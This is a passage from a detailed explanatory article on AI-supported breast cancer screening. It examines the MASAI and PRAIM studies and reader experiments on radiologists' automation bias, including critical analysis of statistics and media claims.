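Lång and colleagues argued that access to the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false alarm rate had stayed the same. That rate shows only that radiologists were not recalling too many healthy women on the software's advice. If low scores wrongly reassured them, there would be more interval cancers, which the researchers could not count until two years later.

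### Testing for non-inferiority

The interval cancer rate was the trial's main outcome. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case saving radiologists' time.

The investigators set the margin at 20 per cent, which on the control group's figures meant accepting up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for much less reading by radiologists. Statistics cannot settle whether that exchange is fair, and a woman invited for screening might choose a different margin from the head of an understaffed clinic.

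Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end was just below 1.20, the limit set for non-inferiority, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers, because that required an upper end below 1.00.

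In other words, where ordinary double reading leaves 176 interval cancers, AI-supported reading might leave as few as 114 or as many as 208.

### The reported 12 per cent reduction

Much of the coverage presented the result as a proven reduction. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries a press release from *The Lancet*, AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". The 12% figure also appears in AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and in *MASAI RCT* (2026), an announcement by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026) described "significant decreases".

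The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, a difference of 11 cancers. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 interval cancers between two groups of this size with the same underlying risk. Gommers and colleagues report a p-value of 0.41, so if AI support made no difference, about four in ten such trials would show a gap at least this large.

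The trial's researchers described the result more cautiously than the headlines did. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes their statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority", meaning it included too few women to be likely to detect a real improvement. A trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 per cent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

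Reports also mentioned fewer aggressive interval cancers in the AI group. Gommers and colleagues counted 43 interval cancers of invasive subtypes that tend to have a worse prognosis, against 59 in the control group, but they present this comparison as descriptive. The difference is encouraging, but chance could explain it. AI support may well reduce interval cancers, and more evidence could show that it does.

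### More sensitive reading

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Radiologists found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see on a mammogram, Hall reports sensitivities of 71.1 per cent in the AI group and 60 per cent in the control group. Sensitivity did not improve for in situ cancers, most of which radiologists already found without AI.

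However, sensitivity can rise without an equal fall in missed cancers. Radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group, with interval cancers included in the totals. The women were assigned at random, so about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, because radiologists found 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer surfaced afterwards.

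Some of that difference may be due to chance. The rest would mean that most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. They would have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused symptoms. Finding them raises sensitivity in each case, but benefits the woman only if earlier treatment helps. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round, where earlier detection should mean fewer advanced cancers in the AI group.

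### What the trial leaves open

The AI group's reading differed from ordinary reading in several ways, and the trial cannot separate their effects. Most examinations had one reader instead of two, and the radiologists knew the AI's scores, could look at its marks, and had an instruction about flagged women.

Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists with AI support read every examination. On mammograms, the radiologists found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group screened earlier without AI. The gain in detection may therefore not depend on sending some examinations to a single reader, although the Spanish women were not randomly assigned. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective trials. Detection was 4 per cent higher when AI replaced one of two radiologists in Sweden,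 and 13.8 per cent higher when it supported single readers in Korea. The review advises against using its own pooled figure because the trials addressed different questions. The German PRAIM study and a British trial of AI as second reader use different arrangements again.

Lång's team plans to run Transpara on the control group's images. They could then test whether the intended bias worked by comparing how radiologists handled low-scoring and high-scoring examinations with and without knowing the score.

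MASAI also had no group in which AI read alone, so it does not show how much better or worse the software would have done without a radiologist. Gommers said in the press release that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still had to read each examination.

The researchers also did not measure whether radiologists understood the output. Their planned outcomes were cancers, recalls, readings and costs. These do not distinguish a radiologist who noticed a tumour because the system marked it from one who recalled a woman only because of her score. MASAI is therefore good evidence that radiologists can screen well with a system that gives no reasons, but it does not test Wadden's claim that they can explain its diagnoses.

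The researchers name further limits. They studied one screening round in one country, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and those with two years' experience or less could not read alone in the AI group. Up to 35 per cent of the women in the target population had an immigrant background, but the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software worked equally well for different groups.

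The software has also changed since the trial. Norwegian researchers compared the trial's version of Transpara with a newer one in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but to only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, almost unchanged from the older version. With either version, only one reader would have examined the mammograms of more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer, under the Swedish rules.

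The commentary *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (Lee and Milch, 2025) lists better cancer detection and lower recall rates among the aims of using AI in screening. MASAI provides strong evidence of better detection but none of lower recall, as the recall rate was 2.1 per cent with AI and 1.9 per cent without it. The trial's researchers have not yet reported whether the method is worth its cost or how it affects later screening rounds.

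Although those answers are not yet available, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, Lång says in Lund University's press release *AI support in breast cancer screening*. She says that starting mainly requires connecting the software to existing computer systems, and she calls for continuous monitoring because the effect of AI may differ between programmes and change over time.

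## The German programme in which AI questions the radiologist's verdict

A system used in Germany shows the radiologist its warnings only after she has called an examination normal, whereas in MASAI she saw the AI's score before she opened the images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how the German system performed in the PRAIM study. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 463,094 women had mammograms at the 12 participating screening sites. The researchers analysed 461,818 of these examinations and left out the rest because of cancellations or missing outcomes. The analysed examinations had been read by 119 radiologists.

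Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. PRAIM kept the country's usual independent double reading, in which a suspicious verdict from either reader sends the case to a consensus conference of both readers and a head radiologist. The sites told women about the software, but the ethics committee did not require their individual consent.

### A tag before reading and an alert after it

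The software comes from Vara, a company in Berlin, and works inside radiologists' mammogram viewer. Its models give each examination a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determine what the radiologist sees. The software tags examinations with very low scores, 56.7 per cent of the total, as "normal" in her worklist before she opens them. Very high scores, given to about 1.5 per cent of examinations, activate a safety net. The remaining examinations, about two in five, get neither.

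The safety net works like this:

1. The radiologist reads the examination without any marks on the images.
2. If she calls it suspicious, no alert appears and the case goes to the consensus conference.
3. If she calls it normal, an alert appears and the viewer marks the suspicious region.
4. She looks again and either accepts the alert, which changes her verdict to suspicious, or rejects it.

The radiologist's first verdict is not completely independent of the AI, because she can see whether the examination has a tag. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 tagged examinations and one in 70 untagged ones. She can therefore infer from a missing tag that cancer is much more likely, but not where to look.

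### From 3,959 alerts to 204 cancers

Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had reported it in Vara's viewer. That gave 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert in only 2,233 of them, because in the others nobody using the viewer had called the examination normal. They accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48 per cent of those they saw. The consensus conferences recalled 541 of these women, about half, and cleared the rest. Of those recalled, 204 had cancer, with 142 invasive cancers and 61 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ.

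The AI showed about eleven alerts for each cancer found this way. Lehman and colleagues estimated that older computer-aided detection produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found. Radiologists can take an alert seriously much more easily when alerts are this rare and this often right.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Their figures do not prove this for every case, because one suspicious verdict is enough for a consensus conference and the other radiologist may already have given one. In their public dataset, an alert counts as accepted if any reader accepted it. The dataset also includes the first and second readers' verdicts, so other researchers could look for cases in which the second radiologist had independently seen something suspicious.

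A smaller German study avoids this problem. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Every examination that Transpara, the software from the Swedish trial, scored 10 then went to the consensus conference, whatever the radiologists had decided. This led to the diagnosis of ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, or 0.65 per 1,000 women. The 204 cancers credited to the safety net in PRAIM amount to 0.78 per 1,000, so that figure is plausible even if somewhat too high.

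Lehnen and colleagues' arrangement required much more discussion. It added 149 recalls and 861 consensus conference cases, and about one in 86 of these additional discussions led to a cancer diagnosis. In PRAIM, about one in five accepted alerts led to one. The difference comes partly from Vara's stricter threshold and partly from the radiologists, who rejected about half of the alerts before they reached a conference.

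### The alerts that radiologists rejected

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody has reported how many of the women concerned had cancer. If cancer had been as common among them as among women whose alerts radiologists accepted, there would have been about 219 cases. The true number is probably much lower, because radiologists should have been better than chance at recognising the weaker alerts. But the published figures do not show whether it was closer to ten or a hundred.

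*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people use AI advice, gives a useful way to sort these decisions. Someone who first disagrees with the advice can be right to change her mind, wrong to change it, right to keep her view or wrong to keep it. The 204 accepted alerts where cancer was found belong to the first category. Most of the other 873 accepted alerts belong to the second, although consensus conferences cleared 536 of those women without further tests and may have missed a few cancers. We do not know how the 1,156 rejected alerts divide between the last two.

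Eisemann and colleagues followed the women for at least 200 days, which is long enough to confirm cancers found at screening but not to count interval cancers. They planned to examine the rejected alerts after two to three years. Someone would then have to compare the location of any cancer diagnosed with the region the software had marked, because a cancer elsewhere in the breast would not necessarily mean that the radiologist had been wrong.

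### When radiologists overruled the tag

In the AI group, radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference because they found them suspicious, although the software had tagged them as normal. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer.

| | AI alert after a normal verdict | Suspicious verdict despite a normal tag |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
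| Recalls | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 1,000 disagreements | 91 | 2.5 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 38 | 1 |

A disagreement was about 37 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis when the AI, rather than the radiologist, found the examination suspicious. This does not mean that the software was the better reader overall, because its makers set the thresholds so that it classified examinations only where it was most confident. Of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, 1,455 came from neither an accepted alert nor an overruled tag, and radiologists found most of these by ordinary reading.

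The 20 cancers are also a minimum count of the software's mistakes, since they include only those that a radiologist noticed. If the tag made radiologists less attentive, they would notice fewer of these cancers. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classified as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, they found 0.13 per 1,000. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small and the two groups differed in other ways.

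Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may be helpful here, because the tag may discourage radiologists from recalling healthy women. The unadjusted figures do not support this, since 12.3 of every 1,000 women with a tag were recalled in the AI group, compared with 10.8 in the control group.

Radiologists read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Vara's viewer has a list that presents tagged examinations one after another for quick reading. But the researchers could measure reading times only in the AI group. Normal-looking mammograms may take less time to read with or without a tag, so we can't tell from the 14-second difference how much time the software saved or how much it reduced radiologists' attention.

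### Radiologists chose which cases to read with AI

PRAIM did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, and could make that choice after seeing the tag. Alexander Katalinic, who led the study, said in an announcement by Vara that an observational design reflected everyday practice and produced results quickly.

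During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to the other program for the rest. The radiologists did this because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other, which was inconvenient at consensus conferences, and because for part of the study Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once.

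Suppose a radiologist has 1,000 examinations, 600 of them tagged as normal, and reads those 600 with AI and the rest without it. Almost all the cancers will be among the other 400, so she will seem to find hardly any cancers with AI. The real imbalance was smaller, with the software classifying 59.4 per cent of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53.3 per cent in the control group. The researchers still considered the bias severe and changed their planned analysis.

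The researchers used overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability *e* that it would be in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether the software classified it as normal. They then gave each examination in the AI group a weight of 1 − *e* and each one in the control group a weight of *e*.

Take a pair of radiologists with 600 tagged and 400 untagged examinations. They use AI for 80 per cent of the tagged ones and 30 per cent of the untagged ones:

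| | Read with AI | Weighted | Read without AI | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 480 | 480 × 0.2 = 96 | 120 | 120 × 0.8 = 96 |
| Untagged | 120 | 120 × 0.7 = 84 | 280 | 280 × 0.3 = 84 |

Before weighting, 80 per cent of the examinations read with AI had a tag, compared with 30 per cent of the others. After weighting, the proportions were the same. A pair of radiologists who always used AI would have no weight in the result, because they would have no examinations read without it for comparison. The result therefore depends most on radiologists who used the software only some of the time.

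### More cancers, but how many more?

The weighting changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, radiologists found 17.6 per cent more cancers with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). The recall rate was 2.5 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which raises the problem of overdiagnosis again. Radiologists found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without it, but the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

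Before weighting, radiologists in the AI group had a higher recall rate, although the software tagged more of their examinations as normal. The tag alone cannot explain this. Most likely, radiologists who recalled many women also tended to use Vara's viewer more often, and the weighting corrects for that by comparing examinations read by the same people. The claim that AI did not raise recalls therefore depends heavily on the weighting.

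Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways. The increase in detection stayed at 17.6 per cent when they added women's age, breast density and screening history, and was 19.0 per cent when they adjusted for each radiologist separately. They also ran a placebo analysis, which replaced the AI with an intervention that could have no effect. The difference was 0.8 per cent, close to the expected zero, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent. They conclude that no bias remained, but an interval that wide cannot exclude a bias of several percentage points, which would matter because the lower limit for the increase in detection is 5.7 per cent.

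The weighting also treats all untagged examinations alike, although some look far more suspicious than others. If all the alerts concerned untagged examinations, 3.7 per cent of untagged examinations in the AI group scored high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 3.3 per cent in the control group. Differences between radiologists or sites may explain this gap, in which case the weighting would correct for it. Otherwise, the AI group had slightly more of the examinations most likely to contain cancer. Anyone could check this by adding the alerts to the analysis, as the data are public.

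Vara had a stake in the outcome. Its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, is the paper's second author, and the University of Lübeck lists PRAIM as an industrial collaboration. But the researchers have published their data and code, and *Code & supporting documents* includes a log of the changes made during peer review. The log shows that they added their causal-graph analysis, a formal justification of which factors to adjust for, in October 2024, long after data collection had ended.

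PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists found more cancers with this system, especially since MASAI, a randomised trial of a different system, also found an increase. The exact size of the increase, 17.6 per cent, is much less certain.

### A simulation in which nobody reads tagged examinations

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations in the AI group. They removed every recall and cancer diagnosis that came from those examinations and kept everything else the same. Radiologists would have read 56.7 per cent fewer examinations. Weighted cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15 per cent lower.

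Detection barely falls in this scenario because radiologists found only 20 cancers in tagged examinations. The programme would have missed those 20 cancers but spared 1,885 women a false alarm, about 94 for each missed cancer. Whether that is acceptable is partly an ethical question, because the women whose cancers are missed are not the ones who benefit.

The researchers call the scenario "fictitious", and the reduction in workload is theoretical because radiologists did read those examinations. Vara's *PRAIM*, an article on the company's website, nevertheless describes the reduction as "not a theoretical efficiency gain". The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well if every case were harder. It also cannot count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, though those women would have been no worse off if no radiologist had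 read their mammograms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that Vara received European certification in September 2026 for a system that does report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist.

### Does it help to read first?

The safety net relies on the old idea that a radiologist should form her own opinion before she sees the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's answers with each X-ray. The other group recorded provisional answers first, then saw the AI's and could change their own.

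Reading first made the radiologists somewhat more independent of the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, 65 per cent of their final answers agreed with it, compared with 71 per cent in the other group. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who had read first were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the others. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and reading first did not take noticeably longer.

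The drawback was that radiologists rarely reconsidered once they had committed to an answer. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5 per cent of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI's advice useful for fewer images (17 against 36 per cent) and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

German radiologists, by contrast, accepted 48 per cent of the alerts they saw. Several differences could explain this. Vara's alert appears only for the most suspicious examinations and requires an answer, while the veterinary radiologists had a long list of AI results that they could ignore, and about half of the findings flagged for them were wrong. When a German radiologist accepts an alert, colleagues also discuss the case before anyone recalls the woman, so a radiologist who is only slightly unsure can change her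 mind without claiming that she now sees a cancer.

This makes the arrangement useful, but a radiologist's acceptance of an alert is therefore weak evidence that they understood it. If the alert had marked ordinary tissue on Carin's mammogram, her radiologist could have accepted it just to let others decide.

### What a colleague could check afterwards

Each alert leaves a record of the radiologist's first verdict, the region the software marked and her response to the alert. If she rejected it, a colleague can re-examine that region and judge whether she was right. Once the screened women's later medical histories are known, the people running the programme can also find out which kinds of alert radiologists tend to reject wrongly.

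The record does not include reasons. The software marks a place without showing what triggered the mark. The public dataset shows whether anyone accepted an alert but has no field for the reason. If a radiologist rejects an alert because she recognises a harmless lymph node, as in Britta's case, her reason is recorded only if she writes it down elsewhere, which would be worth doing in case she later has to defend her decision in court.

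The normal tag is much harder to check because it has no region to inspect and the radiologist sees it before she records her own verdict. In the AI group, 146,859 tagged examinations never went to a consensus conference, because the radiologists agreed with the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that one cannot tell from such agreement whether a person relied on the advice or reached the same conclusion independently.

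For 152,970 women in PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. Comparing the two verdicts on each tagged examination could show whether the one using the viewer overlooked things that her colleague noticed. The public dataset does not identify which radiologist used the viewer, so only someone with access to the original records could make that comparison.

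## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

PRAIM's records cannot show how often radiologists who agreed with the software's normal tag had examined the mammograms themselves. A reader study can come closer to answering this, because researchers choose mammograms with known outcomes, make sure the AI is wrong about some of them, and record what the radiologists decide.

### Two forms of automation bias

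Aviation researchers first described automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In mammography, it can lead to what AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the radiologist accepts the AI's false alarm and calls a normal mammogram suspicious. In an error of omission, the radiologist misses a cancer because the AI did not flag it.

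The radiologist can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, where she may recognise a harmless lymph node, as in Britta's case. If the software misses a cancer, she has no marked spot to check and has to find the cancer herself.

Radiologists can also trust a machine too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. German radiologists may have rejected some of the alerts for this reason.

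### The Cologne experiment

The first clear measurement with AI-style advice came from Cologne in 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A program suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

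| Experience | Radiologists | Average years | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the program's advice was correct, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would not have noticed that some depended on the program far more than others.

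The researchers chose the advised categories themselves and presented them as the output of a new AI product. This let them decide exactly where the advice would be wrong, but a real system might make different errors. It might fail mostly on faint or unusual cancers, where a radiologist would struggle too, or it might make a blunder that she would spot at once.

The figures also do not show how the radiologists would have done alone, since they saw a suggestion with every mammogram. If a radiologist would have rated 60 per cent of the mammograms correctly without help, right advice would have raised her score by about 20 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 40, so only about 40 points of the 60-point gap would be harm. A wrong category also does not always mean a wrong decision about recall, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

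Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that were too high. On a measure of this bias, they scored 4.0, compared with 2.4 for those with moderate experience and 1.2 for the most experienced. They were also less confident in their own ratings.

A later experiment in Munich found a similar pattern using false alarms that a commercial program had actually produced. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists search 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Half the scans contained at least one false alarm. The three least experienced readers firmly ruled out an aneurysm at the falsely marked places in 19 of 30 ratings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30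 ratings both with and without the program.

The beginners also benefited most from the program, which raised their sensitivity from 69 to 100 per cent. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a finding by the AI even if they doubted it. Many were much less worried about aneurysms the program might miss, because they assumed its makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything.

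### The Nottingham experiment

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nottingham, tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. Its ten readers came from the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial system made by Lunit. The system marked every region it scored 10 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and a camera tracked the readers' eyes.

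The researchers knew from pathology or three years of follow-up which women had cancer. They deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong:

| Type of case | Number | Median result without AI | Median result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI missed | 14 | 71% found | 39% found |
| Healthy woman with a false alarm | 14 | 21% cleared | 39% cleared |

In the other 32 cases, the AI correctly marked 26 cancers and marked nothing in six healthy women. A typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers the AI missed when working alone, but only five or six when using the AI. A drop this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.002, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*).

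The result for false alarms is surprising, because readers who simply followed the AI would have cleared fewer healthy women than they did without it, but the readers cleared more. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the system had marked three regions, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores beside suspicious-looking spots may have reassured them. The system's threshold for showing a mark was so low that a "false alarm" could work as mild advice not to worry.

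Together with the Cologne and Munich results, this suggests that experience protects radiologists better against false alarms than against missed cancers. The evidence is thin because the three experiments included at most 18 very experienced readers and tested different tasks. The Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser draws the same contrast in an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). She warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when an update makes it worse.

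### Fewer recalls of every kind

Both changes in Nottingham were towards fewer recalls. The AI may have led readers to overlook particular cancers, or may have made them less willing to recall anyone.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) is a Swedish reader study that used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the double reading and consensus meetings, first without AI and later with a Lunit system. With the AI, their sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 per cent and their specificity rose from 67 to 86 per cent. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent, so the radiologists had moved towards the AI's balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

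Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift from over-reliance, in which a reader makes more mistakes of any kind because the advice is wrong. They think a screening programme could use the shift to its advantage, as MASAI tried to do with its risk scores. The Nottingham readers' eye movements changed only on cases the AI got wrong, which suggests a general reluctance to recall does not fully explain their results.

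In the Swedish study, across the two individual readings, radiologists changed their assessment from suspicious to normal 168 times after seeing the AI's output, and from normal to suspicious only six times. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer. Most of these changes were to findings in the middle of the five-point scale. Radiologists withdrew their suspicion in about a quarter of readings when they had noted only one sign of cancer, but in 6 per cent or fewer when they had noted three or more.

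This bears on Wadden's argument that a clinician who disagrees with the AI can overrule it and say why. Radiologists with several good reasons for their verdict usually stood by it. They deferred to the AI more often when their only evidence was a slight asymmetry, which is how early cancers can look. Double reading did not solve the problem, because both readers and the consensus meeting saw the same AI output. After consensus, the team using AI missed 39 cancers that it had found without AI, and found 16 that it had missed without AI.

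### What the eye movements explain

Taib and colleagues found that readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one place) per second on cancers the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. On healthy women with false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that eye tracking "explained the mechanism" behind the fall in sensitivity.

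That is too strong. Over a 25-second reading, the first difference amounts to 11 fixations instead of about 12. Fixations per second fell by 6 per cent, while the share of these cancers that readers found fell by almost half. One fixation could matter a great deal if it would have landed on the tumour, but an average over the whole examination does not show whether it would have.

The readers may also have seen some of these cancers and misjudged them, which would be a cognitive rather than a perceptual error. If readers dismissed a spot they had seen because the AI had not flagged it, their sensitivity could fall sharply while their eye movements barely changed. The small differences in eye movements fit automation bias, as the researchers say, but do not show which of these errors became more common.

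A Dutch eye-tracking study found a larger change in how radiologists searched, and their results improved. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5 per cent of the breast instead of 11.1 per cent, but they looked at the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4.

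Their accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Given two random mammograms, one with cancer and one without, they would rate the one with cancer as more suspicious 97 times in 100 instead of 93. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 per cent, although chance could explain either change.

Whether a narrower search does harm therefore depends on where the cancer is. A radiologist loses little by spending less time on the rest of the breast when the AI has marked the cancer, but she may miss a cancer in the part she skips. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that a low score probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. She acknowledges that wrong advice could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk relatively low because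 AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

### A gain among general radiologists

A week after the Nottingham paper, *Radiology* published a study of AI in everyday American practice, where general radiologists rather than breast specialists read about 70 per cent of screening mammograms. The study compared 577,742 mammograms from before and after 109 facilities introduced a system from the company DeepHealth. McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) had presented the results at a conference the previous autumn, in *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*.

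The 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before they began using the AI system and 4.99 after. Breast specialists found 4.76 per 1,000 with the system, an improvement that was not statistically significant. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that the general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06 to 10.4 per cent. That is about 11 additional recalls for each additional cancer found, compared with about one in MASAI.

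The gain came partly from an extra review, because the system could send an examination to a breast specialist when the radiologist had cleared it but the AI had flagged it as suspicious. The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, and its lead author works for DeepHealth. The researchers had no data on interval cancers, so they could not tell whether radiologists had begun to overlook cancers that the AI missed. Overall detection can rise despite such a loss if the gains are larger.

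### How average gains and losses on AI errors fit together

Pesapane compares the Nottingham and DeepHealth results and concludes that "the human being reading beside" the algorithm reconciles them. But the same radiologists, with the same habits, could produce both results if the AI's error rate changed.

Let *m* be the share of cancers that the AI misses. Let *g* be the rise in the radiologist's sensitivity on cancers the AI marks, and *l* the fall on cancers it misses. Her overall sensitivity then changes by

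(1 − *m*)*g* − *ml*.

The loss *l* in Nottingham was 32 percentage points, from 71 to 39 per cent. Assume, for illustration, that AI support raises her sensitivity on the cancers it marks from 80 to 90 per cent, so that *g* is 10 points. For every 100 cancers:

| Cancers the AI misses | Found without AI | Found with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.6 | 87.5 | +7.9 |
| 10 | 79.1 | 84.9 | +5.8 |
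| 24 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0 |
| 35 | 76.9 | 72.2 | −4.7 |

The break-even point is a miss rate of *g*/(*g* + *l*), here 10/42, or about 24 per cent. If the AI misses a larger share of cancers than that, the radiologist would do better without it. The last row matches the Nottingham test set, in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35 per cent. A radiologist who loses nearly half of the cancers the AI misses can still find more cancers overall with the AI than without it, if the AI misses few enough.

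The average also doesn't show that AI support helps some women and harms others. In the second row, a radiologist with AI support finds nine more cancers among the women whose tumours the AI marks, but misses about three unmarked cancers that the same radiologist would have found without it.

It is hard to say which row describes real screening. The AI in the Swedish reader study missed 31 per cent of cancers, but the radiologists who originally read the mammograms also missed many of these, and the AI cannot cause a radiologist to miss a cancer she would not have found anyway. In PRAIM's control group, only about 2 per cent of the cancers found at screening came from examinations that the software had classified as normal. That figure would be higher for software that clears examinations less cautiously.

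In a Dutch study quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), AI missed some cancers that radiologists recalled and detected a similar number that radiologists missed. A radiologist and an AI system could therefore find more cancers together than either does alone, provided the radiologist keeps finding the ones the AI misses.

### Why the test sets contain so many errors

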